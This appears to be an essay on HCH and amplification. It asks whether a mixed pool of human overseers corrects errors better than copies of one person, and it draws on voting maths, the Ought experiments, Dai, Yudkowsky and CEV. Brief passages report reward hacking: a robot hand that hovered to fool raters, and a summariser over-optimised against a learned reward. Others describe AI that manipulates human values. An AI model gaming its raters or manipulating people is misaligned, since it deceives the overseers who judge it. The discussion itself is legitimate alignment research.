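Both designs average ten faulty nodes per tree. A single template concentrates them in one tree out of a hundred, whereas mixed nodes spread them over nearly every tree. In this example, replacing copies with different people and changing nothing else therefore makes HCH far worse.

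Panels reduce this risk. A panel of three goes wrong only if at least two members have the fault, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. A tree of 1,000 nodes then fails about 26% of the time. Panels of five reduce this to about 1%, the same as with a single template, and panels of seven to about 0.03%.

Three parallel trees, each filled with copies of a different person, also fail about 0.03% of the time, but they need 3,000 answers, compared with 7,000 for panels of seven. This advantage comes from assuming that 99 people in 100 have no fault at all. It may be more realistic to suppose that everyone has some quirk. The last column of the table assumes that each person goes wrong on 1% of questions, that different people go wrong on different questions, and that every node poses a different question.

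| Design | Failure rate if 1 person in 100 is faulty on every question | Failure rate if everyone is faulty on 1 question in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 1% | 99.996% |
| Mixed nodes | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| Panels of three | 26% | 26% |
| Panels of five | 1% | 1% |
| Panels of seven | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three parallel trees | 0.03% | Nearly 100% |

If everyone has quirks, every parallel tree contains about ten bad nodes, so all the trees give ruined answers and voting among them doesn't help. Panels catch these errors before they spread. Parallel trees are therefore the more efficient protection against a few thoroughly unsuitable people, but panels are better if most people are sound on most topics and odd about a few. The second case seems closer to how people are, so panels are the better default for a mixed pool.

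*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting at every step on a far larger scale, with a language model instead of people. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. The researchers split the task into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one was a set number of votes, k, ahead of any other. They also threw out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because these suggested errors that might recur across samples. The system made all the moves without a mistake.

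If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins such a race with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, which gives a failure rate of about 1% over the whole puzzle. Each step needs slightly more than four votes on average. Stopping as soon as one answer has the required lead takes far fewer votes than the fixed panel sizes in the table suggest.

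But the votes all came from a single model answering repeatedly, so voting could remove only its random errors, the equivalent of Hugh's occasion noise. Meyerson and colleagues note that the method needs steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model had chosen the same wrong move every time, more votes would not have corrected it.

The same limit applies to a mixed pool when most people share a fault. Suppose 60% of people have the fault that ruins a tree. A single template then gives a good answer 40% of the time, while a majority vote among seven parallel trees does so only 29% of the time. Adding more trees lowers that figure further, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong. With panels of seven, the chance of an error at any one node rises from 60% to 71%, and a tree of 1,000 such nodes is almost certain to fail. When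 a fault is this common, a single template picked at random is the better choice.

Voting can still work when fewer than half of people have the fault, but it may need very large panels. If 40% of people have the fault, keeping the whole tree's failure rate to 1% takes a panel of about 450 people at every node. An idealised HCH tree could use panels that large because it has unlimited resources, but a real system that approximates it might not be able to.

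### Trees that can survive a bad node

A single wrong step ruins a Towers of Hanoi solution or a proof, but many other questions can be answered well despite some mistakes. In the waste store example, the copy who discounted distant harm made a serious error, which reduced the answer from $25 million to $5 million, but a small mistake about the cost of paint would hardly have mattered. The person one level up might also notice a strange answer and ignore it.

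Suppose only one faulty answer in 100 ruins the final answer. Mixed nodes now fail 9.5% of the time instead of 99.996%, and panels of three fail 0.3% of the time. One template still fails 1% of the time, because a faulty Hugh gives 1,000 faulty answers and at least one of them is almost sure to ruin the final answer. Mixed nodes without voting therefore remain worse than copies of one template. Lowering the share of faulty answers that do such damage narrows the gap but never reverses it, as long as all that matters is whether the final answer is ruined.

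The comparison changes when the size of the error matters. Suppose the 1,000 nodes each estimate one item in the budget for sealing the store, and a faulty person overestimates every item by $1,000. With one template, there is a 1% chance that the total is $1 million too high. With mixed nodes, about ten items are too high, so the total is usually about $10,000 too high. The average error is $10,000 either way, but the average squared error is about ninety times smaller with mixed nodes because they avoid the rare $1 million error. If some people's faults lead them to overestimate and others' to underestimate, some of the errors also cancel.

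A mixed pool without voting therefore suits questions where the tree adds up many small judgments. It is dangerous for long chains of reasoning where every step must be correct, and panels are worth the extra overseers for those questions.

### Does diversity help a group find better answers?

Voting can only choose among answers that someone has proposed, but a mixed pool might also find answers that Hugh would never have thought of. Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known mathematical argument for this kind of benefit in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their result is about searching for answers and is separate from Page's formula relating a crowd's error to its diversity, which is about averaging.

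In this model, every possible solution to a problem has a value, and problem solvers look for the solution with the highest value. Each solver has a fixed method of looking for improvements. The first solver starts from some solution, moves to a better one whenever they find one, and stops when they can't. The next solver carries on from that point. The group stops only at a solution that no member can improve.

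Hong and Page simulated this with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes. One with the steps 1, 4 and 11, for example, checked the point one place ahead, then four ahead, then eleven ahead, moving each time it found a higher value. With steps of up to 20 places, there are 6,840 such solvers. The ten that did best alone averaged 93.5 when they worked together, while ten chosen at random averaged 96.1. The best solvers resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

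They also proved a theorem from four main assumptions: solvers never make a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver in the pool, and one solver is better on average than any other. According to the paper, it follows that a large enough group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a still larger draw.

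*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) gives a counterexample to the theorem with four solutions, two of which tie for second place. One solver moves from the first tied solution to the second, and another moves back. Neither solution leaves every solver stuck, but the group never reaches the best one. Ruling out ties fixes the theorem.

Thompson's larger complaint is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers working together will succeed, and that any one solver, however often copied, will sometimes fail. If each throw of a die selects one of six solvers, fifty throws will almost certainly select every solver at least once, while 10,000 throws will select the best solver well over fifty times. The "best fifty" of those 10,000 are then fifty copies of one solver, and they lose to a group selected by fifty throws, which contains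 that solver and the other five. Thompson points out that this is no guide to hiring, since employers can't choose from many copies of each applicant.

This complaint has less force for HCH, which is unusual in that someone could choose clones. Choosing between a tree of Hughs and a mixed pool is close to choosing between fifty copies of the best solver and a group of different solvers. But the model assumes that extra copies are useless because each would get stuck exactly where the first did, whereas copies of Hugh can at least divide a question among themselves.

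The third assumption is a bigger problem. If, for each wrong answer, somebody in the pool can improve on it, then no wrong answer traps everyone. The theorem thus assumes that species-wide blind spots don't exist, so it can't show that a mixed pool would overcome them.

The simulation is more informative on this point because it doesn't satisfy that assumption. Thompson observes that all the solvers will get stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is within the next 20 places, which happens only about 1% of the time. So the solvers nearly always share some blind spots. The random team still beat the team of top performers by about 2.6 points out of 100, but it fell short of the maximum. It seems that a mixed pool of overseers could likewise avoid some of the errors that similar people share, but not those that everyone shares.

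Even this gain may not be due to diversity itself. Thompson reproduced the simulation and chose teams to be as diverse as possible by the paper's own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Two later works are also sceptical. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the clones and derives an opposing theorem, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the original models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't reliably show when.

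Hong and Page's model also differs from HCH in that all its solvers can see which of two solutions is better, so an improvement found by one immediately benefits the whole group. On a panel of seven, the other six may outvote the one person who knows about clay linings. Voting removes rare knowledge in the same way it removes rare faults, unless the members explain their reasons first and the rest can tell a good reason from a bad one. This is a good argument for including the discussion in Christiano's procedure rather than relying on a silent vote.

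### Ought's experiments with strangers

Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people could solve hard problems in small pieces, as HCH requires. Goldhaber and Evans describe one experiment in *Solving math problems by relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with a problem before passing the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

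The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The longest relay involved 41 people and failed, probably because one incorrect line of code was never fixed. Nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. This is a real case of many different people failing to correct one person's slip, even though each could have recognised it if someone had pointed to it.

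One player later described sometimes receiving ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. Turns went better when the previous person had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

These results are weak evidence against a mixed pool. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and that the experiment included no rigorous comparison with people working alone. It also didn't compare strangers with one person who forgets everything every ten minutes, which would be the fair comparison with a tree of Hughs. The player remarked that the relay felt a lot like returning to one's own abandoned project, so much of the difficulty may have come from lost context, which would affect copies too. The relay also passed all the work through each person in turn, whereas HCH divides it into separate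 branches.

A second experiment was closer to the panel design. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make claims about them that were almost certainly true or false. The experts then built an argument for each claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

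Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the more detailed arguments and the most favourable rule for combining judgments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This 69% accuracy shows that people who each see a fragment of an argument can jointly detect some bad arguments. But Ought chose the rule after seeing the results. Under other rules, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

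The judges also shared a tendency to believe what they read. Their average confidence was usually above 50% even when the claim was false, so averaging their judgments would have let more false claims through, as expected when judges share a bias. The most favourable rule did better by relying on roughly the most doubtful judge at each step. This corrected for the shared lean towards "true", but finding the rule required claims whose truth the experimenters already knew. The same method can't be used to decide how much distant suffering should count, because there are no known answers to check against.

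Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. The experiments do not show how a large, practised and diverse pool would perform.

### When different people mean different things

Copies of Hugh use words the same way, while strangers may not. Suppose Hugh asks an engineer whether the store poses "a serious risk" of leaking. Hugh would call a one-in-two chance serious, but the engineer would use the word even for one in ten thousand. If the risk is one in ten thousand, the engineer truthfully answers yes, and Hugh plans for a leak that will almost certainly never happen. A panel of engineers wouldn't help, because they would all truthfully say yes.

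Small misunderstandings add up in a deep tree. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, ten in a row preserve it only 60% of the time. Ought ran into a version of this problem with a claim that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations supporting the claim, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults, but this was clear only from the full review. Copies of a single judge would have found the quotations ambiguous too, so using a single template prevents only misunderstandings that come from differences between people.

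Asking for numbers would have prevented the confusion about serious risks, and a common manual with definitions and worked examples could prevent many others. Hong and Page, whose model ignores the cost of communication, suggest hiring people who see problems in similar terms but search for solutions in different ways. But training people to understand one another can also teach them the same mistakes. If the manual defines harm as harm to people now alive, every panel will ignore the people near the leaking store, however varied its members were before they read it. A designer would have to standardise the language but not the judgments, and the two are hard to separate on moral questions.

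### When different people want different things

The case for voting treats disagreement as a sign that someone has made a mistake. This is reasonable when the question is whether the store will leak. But if Hugh cares more about his own grandchildren and someone else cares equally about everyone, they might still disagree after correcting every error of fact and reasoning. Averaging their answers then gives a compromise between their values, which might be fair but isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

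Compromises of this kind can also be incoherent. Suppose three people agree that the country should pay to seal the store only if it will probably leak and harm in 300 years matters as much as harm today. They answer as follows:

| | Will it probably leak? | Does distant harm matter as much? | Should the country pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | Yes | No | No |
| Second person | No | Yes | No |
| Third person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
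| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

With panels, a majority says yes to each subquestion, so the tree's answer is to pay. With parallel trees, each person reaches their own conclusion, and a majority is against paying. The same people with the same opinions produce opposite answers under the two designs, though nobody has reasoned badly. So whoever chooses the design may be deciding the question without realising it.

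People with different values also have a reason to mislead one another to get the result they want. Copies of Hugh have little reason to do this because they want the same things. In a mixed pool, someone who badly wants the store sealed might exaggerate the chance of a leak, knowing that the person above discounts the future. Panels limit the influence of one such person, but not of a majority who want the same outcome.

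This changes the tree's purpose. Christiano offered HCH as a way to specify one person's enlightened judgment. When the panels in the table recommend paying, only one of the three people holds that judgment, and in larger examples it could be that nobody does. Some people might accept this, since the waste store affects everyone and there's no obvious reason why Hugh should decide. But they would need to argue separately that the pool's procedure is fair, because they could no longer appeal to what Hugh would think on reflection.

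Parallel trees avoid part of this problem by keeping each person's judgment separate until the final vote, but they leave individual quirks uncorrected. Another option is to divide the work by subject. Hugh could ask mixed panels about the clay lining, the cost of repairs and the chance of a leak, and ask copies of himself how much distant suffering should count. The pool would then correct many of his factual errors without overriding his values, but it would not correct his discount on distant suffering.

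## The case that shared moral faults survive any human committee

If nearly everyone discounts distant suffering as Hugh does, a mixed pool will discount it too. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly all humans share some moral faults.
2. Averaging and voting preserve whatever error the members of a group have in common.
3. A group of humans can check its moral judgments only against other human judgments.
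4. Therefore no choice of human members removes the shared faults.

The claim about averaging follows from the earlier mathematics, in which the error from shared bias remained however many people and cultures joined. Unlike guesses about the weight of Galton's ox, moral judgments have no outside check. A crowd that misjudged the ox could weigh it, but no instrument measures how much the pain of people in 300 years should count, and some philosophers doubt that there is a right answer to measure.

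A moral fault that nearly everyone shares still has exceptions. Suppose 2% of people feel that distant pain counts in full. A tree of 1,000 different people will contain about 20 of them, but they will form a majority on a panel of seven only about five times in a million. Someone could fill the whole tree with such people, but only after deciding that they are right, and whoever chooses the members probably belongs to the other 98%. So the claim that shared faults survive any human committee is slightly too strong. It holds when the people choosing the members haven't noticed the fault and the procedure counts opinions without hearing reasons. If the procedure does hear reasons, a lone dissenter with a good argument might persuade the rest.

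The main danger may be faults that only some people have, rather than shared ones. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries most about malevolent traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and about fanatical ideologies. A mixed pool with panels is a good defence against these faults as long as the people who have them are a minority.

### Values formed on familiar cases

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose posts are listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, offers a reason to expect faults that everyone shares. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, which is called distributional shift. They also fall for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of either weakness. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a similar description of a person as "a really badly designed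 AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands", and as "safe" only in the sense of having passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

Dai's example is a game on a very powerful computer in which creatures that seem to have feelings have evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, even if the player never means to resume it? Does it matter if the player can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from its random seed, or if identical copies of them already exist elsewhere in the galaxy or on the same computer? Does the player owe them happier lives than the game would give them? Leaving the game on may not be the safe choice either, because it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

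One reader answered with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the great wrong is destroying something unique and irreplaceable. On this view, the player may pause a saved game that might resume one day, and may delete spare copies. Dai replied with a universe of two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing irreplaceable, and the principle seems to permit pressing the button. In a second version, the creature can observe the other, which is suffering terribly with no prospect of relief. The principle then seems to forbid ending the suffering, because the victim is a unique source of knowledge. The reader answered that the principle was meant only for more realistic cases.

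This exchange supports Dai's point that rules that work in familiar cases can fail badly in strange ones. But Dai's objection also relies on intuition. Most people will agree at once that the creature shouldn't press the button for a small reward, even though they have never encountered such a creature. People seem to have firm moral intuitions about some strange questions and none about others, and nobody knows in advance which are which.

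A mixed pool wouldn't solve either problem. If people can't tell whether identical copies matter, adding voters doesn't help, and if most people lean the wrong way, adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. Including people from many cultures widens the pool's range of experience, but none of that experience involves creatures that can be copied.

Some of Dai's readers thought that people are better protected from error than he allowed. One pointed out that gut feelings often stop bad reasoning, as when a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people and the theorist recoils. Dai doubted that gut feelings are reliable outside the situations that shaped them, but came to think that instinct and explicit reasoning could check each other. This fails when both err in the same direction, for instance when people reason their way to what they already want. Another reader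 noted that explicit reasoning has coped well with conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. This is clearly true of engineering, where a bad bridge falls down, but less clear for ethics, where people may make a mistake without noticing any consequences.

Dai also worries that AI systems could exploit these weaknesses, even by accident. A system that searches for what people like most may find new addictions, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation is easier than defending against it, because a manipulator can check whether the target has changed their mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would protect people's values but also stop them from improving. A mixed tree offers little protection against an argument that appeals to nearly everyone.

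In a later post, Dai described a shared fault in how people approach morality. Drawing on the journalist Will Storr, he suggests that most people use morality to gain status by showing that they meet the local standard of virtue. Competition can push that standard to extremes. His example is filial piety in China, which became so demanding that one role model was someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. Dai thinks many alignment researchers instead picture people as unsure of their values and eager to reason their way to better ones, which he believes is true of moral philosophers and few others.

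Groups differ in what they count as virtue, so a mixed pool would cancel many of their local standards, but people in every group compete for status. Panel members who want to impress one another may reward confidence and punish honest doubt, even if they disagree about what counts as virtue. Storr's evidence is fairly thin. He cites a study of 11,672 American organ donations, of which only 31 were anonymous, but many living donors give to relatives, who know where the organ came from. A commenter also argued that moral philosophers compete for status in a group that awards it for different things, and Dai agreed. If so, competition for status can favour careful reasoning in groups that reward such reasoning.

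### What a search does to a shared error

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about AI systems that learn from human ratings. Raters make predictable errors, so a system that predicts ratings accurately has learned the errors along with the values. If it then looks for the highest possible rating, it will favour answers that people overrate.

Random errors do much less damage than consistent ones. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Consistent errors can make a wrong label the most common one, in which case more data with the same errors only reinforces it.

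In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball using people's judgments of video clips. Instead, it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. Raters from any country could have made this mistake because they all saw the ball from the same angle, so adding a second camera would have helped more than adding another rater.

Searching also changes what a mixed pool can achieve. Suppose a tree produces 10,000 proposals for dealing with the waste store, and someone picks the one that looks best. The proposals' true values have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each person's own errors in rating them also have a standard deviation of 10, and the errors that everyone shares have one of 5. If all three follow bell curves and vary independently, the chosen proposal will on average look like this, measured against an average proposal:

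| Who picks | True value | Part of the rating due to shared error | Part due to personal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 25.7 | 6.4 | 25.7 |
| A very large mixed panel | 34.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| A perfect judge | 38.5 | 0 | 0 |

The panel chooses much better than Hugh, but the proposal it chooses has a larger shared error than his, because once personal errors cancel, only shared error can make a worse proposal look better. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is mild. But if people everywhere wildly overrate a few terrible proposals, a thorough search will find one, and the panel will choose it with great confidence.

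Yudkowsky expects the result to be fatal if the system doing the search is powerful enough. A common reply is that today's language models don't search this hard, because they learn mostly by predicting text and are only then adjusted somewhat using ratings. OpenAI researchers tested the effect of more adjustment on a summary-writing model in 2020. People liked its summaries better after a little adjustment and worse after a lot, while the score the model was maximising kept rising. That score was a second model's prediction of human ratings, so the experiment mainly shows a search exploiting errors in the prediction. It doesn't show how often a search would find errors that all humans make.

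### The same mind, thinking for longer

Yudkowsky also questioned whether a tree of copies can overcome the limits of the person copied. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out his objections alongside Christiano's replies. Capability amplification is Christiano's plan to build a more capable AI by combining many copies of a weaker one, much as HCH combines copies of Hugh.

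Yudkowsky liked one feature of the plan very much. An exact imitation of a person is exactly as well aligned as that person, so it has no hidden aims that the person lacks. By the same reasoning, it also has all the person's faults.

Yudkowsky's main comparison is with Go. The program AlphaGo learned from its own searches, and the rules of Go determined who had won. He imagines a different network, whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Engineers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, then run the second for another 200 rounds, and so on. If the original can't keep improving indefinitely, its successors can't either, because they have only the opinion the network settles on and nothing outside them shows whether their play is getting better. Amplification therefore works only to the extent that the original system could become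 very smart by itself, given enough time.

Moral questions look more like the second case, since nobody announces who has won. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". Neither of them offered evidence on this point. If Hugh would still discount distant suffering after a million years of honest thought, no tree of Hughs will correct him. But the fault isn't an obstacle for HCH if he would drop it in the second week, even if everyone on Earth shares it today.

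Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, and said he would be more or less content to see certain people given the keys to the universe, expecting them to hand the keys back. He was more worried about nodes that each work for a day and never see the whole picture. If good people each operate one small part of a computer that none of them understands, their goodness doesn't affect what the computer does. A committee may therefore keep its members' faults but lose their virtues. Christiano replied that bad behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation inside a system, and that he hoped to combine agents without introducing those kinds. Mixing the pool doesn't solve the problem of nodes seeing too little, since people who each see a thousandth of a plan are equally unable to judge it, whatever their country or profession.

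### Williams's unrecognised catastrophe

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that modern Western societies are probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible. One of his examples is slavery in the United States, for which he blames people who bought the products of slave labour as well as slave owners.

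One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Almost every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They recognized their moral progress without seeing how much further they had to go, and Williams argues that people today are in the same position. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is unlikely to be the first.

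His other argument is disjunctive, meaning that it relies on there being many separate ways to be wrong. A society might be wrong about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign wars, poverty abroad or its duties to future people. On many of these questions it can err in either direction, such as by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent questions, someone is 95% sure that a society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is making none is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not making at least one.

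This figure depends on how the mistakes are related. If all 15 would stem from a single error, such as a false view of who matters morally, the chance that something is wrong is only 5%. If no two can occur together, it is 75%. Williams thinks his estimate is conservative because some of the mistakes exclude one another and a full list would be far longer. But a species-wide bias would make many mistakes occur together, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but makes any that occurs broader.

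Both arguments concern societies, and they support the case against a mixed pool only if the whole species shares the faults. History suggests that many past faults were not shared this widely. Abolitionists opposed slavery while it was legal, and enslaved people rebelled and escaped. Williams quotes Henry David Thoreau, who wrote in 1849 that a just man's true place under an unjust government is prison. These were errors of a majority, or of the people in power, rather than of everyone. If one person in ten rejects a practice, the practice will still win a vote, but a large pool contains plenty of people who can explain what is wrong with it.

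A randomly drawn pool would also include victims. The assemblies that upheld slavery had no enslaved members, whereas a pool drawn from everyone alive at the time would have had many. This helps only victims who can join, so a mixed pool is weakest on faults that harm those who can't, such as animals and the people who will live near the waste store in 300 years.

People who rightly dissent on one moral question may be wrong about the next, as most abolitionists in 1800 were about interracial marriage. Suppose there are 15 widespread faults, and each person independently has a one in ten chance of being free of any given one. A group of 100 will have about ten people who can see each fault, but the chance that a given person sees all 15 is one in a quadrillion. A varied group that listens to its minorities would then do better than any one wise person.

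Historical evidence is also biased towards faults that people corrected. We call slavery a catastrophe because somebody noticed and eventually convinced the rest. A fault that no human has noticed would have no dissenters and no historical record. The frequency of dissent in known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many unnoticed faults exist.

Williams tries to give an example of a blind spot. Perhaps the nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain let a dominant mind give orders to a subordinate one, rather than uniting the halves into a single mind. America would then contain 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. But Williams could think of this example, and readers can look into it. Any fault that someone can describe is at least open to human inspection, so the claim that some faults are invisible to everyone can never have a clear example. It has to rest on indirect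 arguments, such as Williams's induction or Dai's comparison with machine learning.

Present-day dissent is easier to find. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a blog post with the same title as Williams's paper, says that factory farming is already such a catastrophe. If that is right, factory farming is another case where the majority is wrong and a vocal minority objects.

Williams doubts that societies can protect themselves by guarding against each possible mistake, because precautions against one mistake often increase the risk of the opposite one. He recommends faster intellectual progress and policies that are easy to reverse. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. The lesson for HCH is to treat a committee's moral answers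 as provisional, no matter how large a majority supports them.

### What extrapolation could remove

CEV is based on what people would want after certain changes, so it doesn't have to be bound by their present judgments. Each change could remove a different kind of shared fault.

| Change | Shared fault it could remove | Shared fault it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Indifference to animals among people who wrongly believe that they feel little | Indifference among people who know exactly what animals feel |
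| Thought faster | Valuing 1,000 lives hardly more than 100, while believing that every life counts equally | A bias that is consistent with everything else the person believes |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Favouritism towards one's own group among people who regret it | The same favouritism among people who are proud of it |
| Had grown up farther together | Prejudice that fades as people get to know one another | Disregard for those who can't take part, such as future people |

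"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. In his example of wishing to be better, Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

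Hugh's discount could have several causes. If he assumes that medicine will make the illness harmless, better information will correct him. If he also believes that a person's date of birth has no moral importance, more thought should reveal that this conflicts with his discount. If he feels less for distant people but wishes he didn't, CEV can take that wish into account. But if he knows the facts, has thought the matter through and is glad to put his own time first, only growing up further with other people could change his mind, and those people won't include anyone who will live near the leak.

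Extrapolating people's wish to be better could also strengthen their moral faults if Dai is right about status. People who treat morality as a display of virtue might wish above all to be more devoted to their present standards. Dai imagines them asking an AI to make them more moral and partly meaning that they want fewer doubts.

### When everyone agrees on the mistake

CEV still starts from the same humans, and it gives most weight to wishes that are widespread, strong and clear. A fault that survives extrapolation in nearly everyone may produce wishes that are all three. Disagreement limits the influence of personal and cultural faults but not of shared ones, which averaging also fails to reduce.

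Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of humanity is nice, or would become so. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent, feeling beings and torture them, since the voters would give up nothing. He called this a real possibility but refused to bias the process against it, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morals on everybody. He preferred an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who could review the outcome and veto it. If CEV failed, the programmers might instead extrapolate from an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them about three attempts in all.

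A Last Judge can catch an outcome that horrifies people today. But the judge is human, and would see nothing wrong with a result that reflects a fault everyone shares. The judge might also reject a good result. Yudkowsky thinks any good future is bound to contain something that shocks us, just as modern America would have shocked people in 1800.

Yudkowsky also proposed making it easier to block an action than to bring one about. Warnings from people's much wiser future selves would carry weight even if nobody today could follow their reasons, while positive instructions would need more agreement. This could help when only some extrapolated people recognise a shared fault. A sizeable minority who came to see neglect of the waste store as a horror might be able to stop it without convincing everyone. But he came to doubt that these rules belonged in the starting design, because they could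 make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct.

Yudkowsky's best argument for CEV is a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda terrorists are building a superintelligence, sincerely want not to ruin the future, and ask for his advice. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, so he would advise them to extrapolate, and to include the whole world. They would have reason to tell him the same. Each side hopes that the procedure will free the other from its deepest errors. The argument is persuasive for errors that divide the two sides, because at least one side can see each of them, but neither would think to guard against an error they share.

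Giving influence to moral theories instead of people might weaken the link between a view's popularity and its influence. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour what they call a parliamentary approach, in which competing moral theories hold seats according to their plausibility. A theory that counts all suffering equally, whenever it occurs, could then hold many seats even if few people find it intuitive. Humans would still have to judge which theories are plausible, but they may find it easier to recognise a good argument against discounting suffering because of when it occurs than to lose the inclination to discount it.

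### Choosing one's own experiences

Dai suggested another way to get better judgment from flawed people. An AI could ultimately answer to a group of idealised humans, such as detailed computer emulations of people living together in a safe and familiar virtual world. These people would face fewer situations that human values can't handle, and nobody outside could manipulate them. The AI would learn from ordinary people at first, because running such a world would be impractical, and it could discard what it had learned if those people became corrupted.

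Another researcher objected that people in a difficult situation may judge it better than people who think about it from somewhere comfortable. Someone who has never been poor, for example, might make bad decisions about poverty. Christiano replied that idealised people needn't stay comfortable. They could choose whichever experiences they thought would best help them reach correct views, without the limits of time, money and technology that real people face. The objector largely accepted this, but wondered whether anyone would volunteer for torture, even if it would teach them something important about suffering.

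Christiano acknowledged that idealisation can itself distort judgment. Idealised people might work out that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. They might also favour their own interests over those of the real people they are supposed to represent.

The reply answers the worry about sheltered judges, but it helps less with faults that people don't suspect. Hugh will seek out experiences that might correct his discount only if he thinks it may be wrong, and if nearly everyone shares it, nobody around him is likely to question it. He could avoid this problem by following a general rule, such as spending a simulated year as each kind of person his decisions affect. He would then live beside the leaking store and fall ill, and might find it hard to keep counting that illness at a fifth of its full weight.

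## The case that deliberation removes shared errors without diversity

The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead to nearly everyone, so asking observers from more countries doesn't correct the error. But one person can correct it by holding a small coin at arm's length next to the moon in both positions and seeing that the moon is the same size.

Some biases of judgment may be universal when people answer quickly but disappear once somebody checks. If so, the argument that shared faults survive any human committee is weaker than it looks, because it mainly concerns groups that pool their opinions. An HCH tree can also measure, calculate and check its own work, even if every member is a copy of Hugh. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell draw a similar distinction in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They expect people's direct answers to come mostly from fast, intuitive judgment,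 and want alignment methods to use slow, deliberate judgment as well.

### Splitting the question

Scope neglect is the tendency to value saving 200,000 lives only slightly more than saving 2,000. Suppose Hugh, asked directly, would spend $900 million on a vaccination programme that saves 2,000 people and $1 billion on one that saves 200,000. He would then be paying $450,000 per life in the smaller programme and $5,000 in the larger, though he believes every life counts equally.

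In an HCH tree, Hugh can put three questions to three copies instead:

- How much should the country spend to save one life?
- How many lives would the programme save?
- Does a life count for less if the programme saves others too?

The first copy answers $1 million, the second looks up the number of victims, and the third says no. A fourth copy multiplies and gets $2 billion for the smaller programme and $200 billion for the larger one. Scope neglect arises when someone responds to a large number of victims with a single feeling. None of these copies has to do that, because the copy who values a life doesn't know how many there are, and a different copy counts them.

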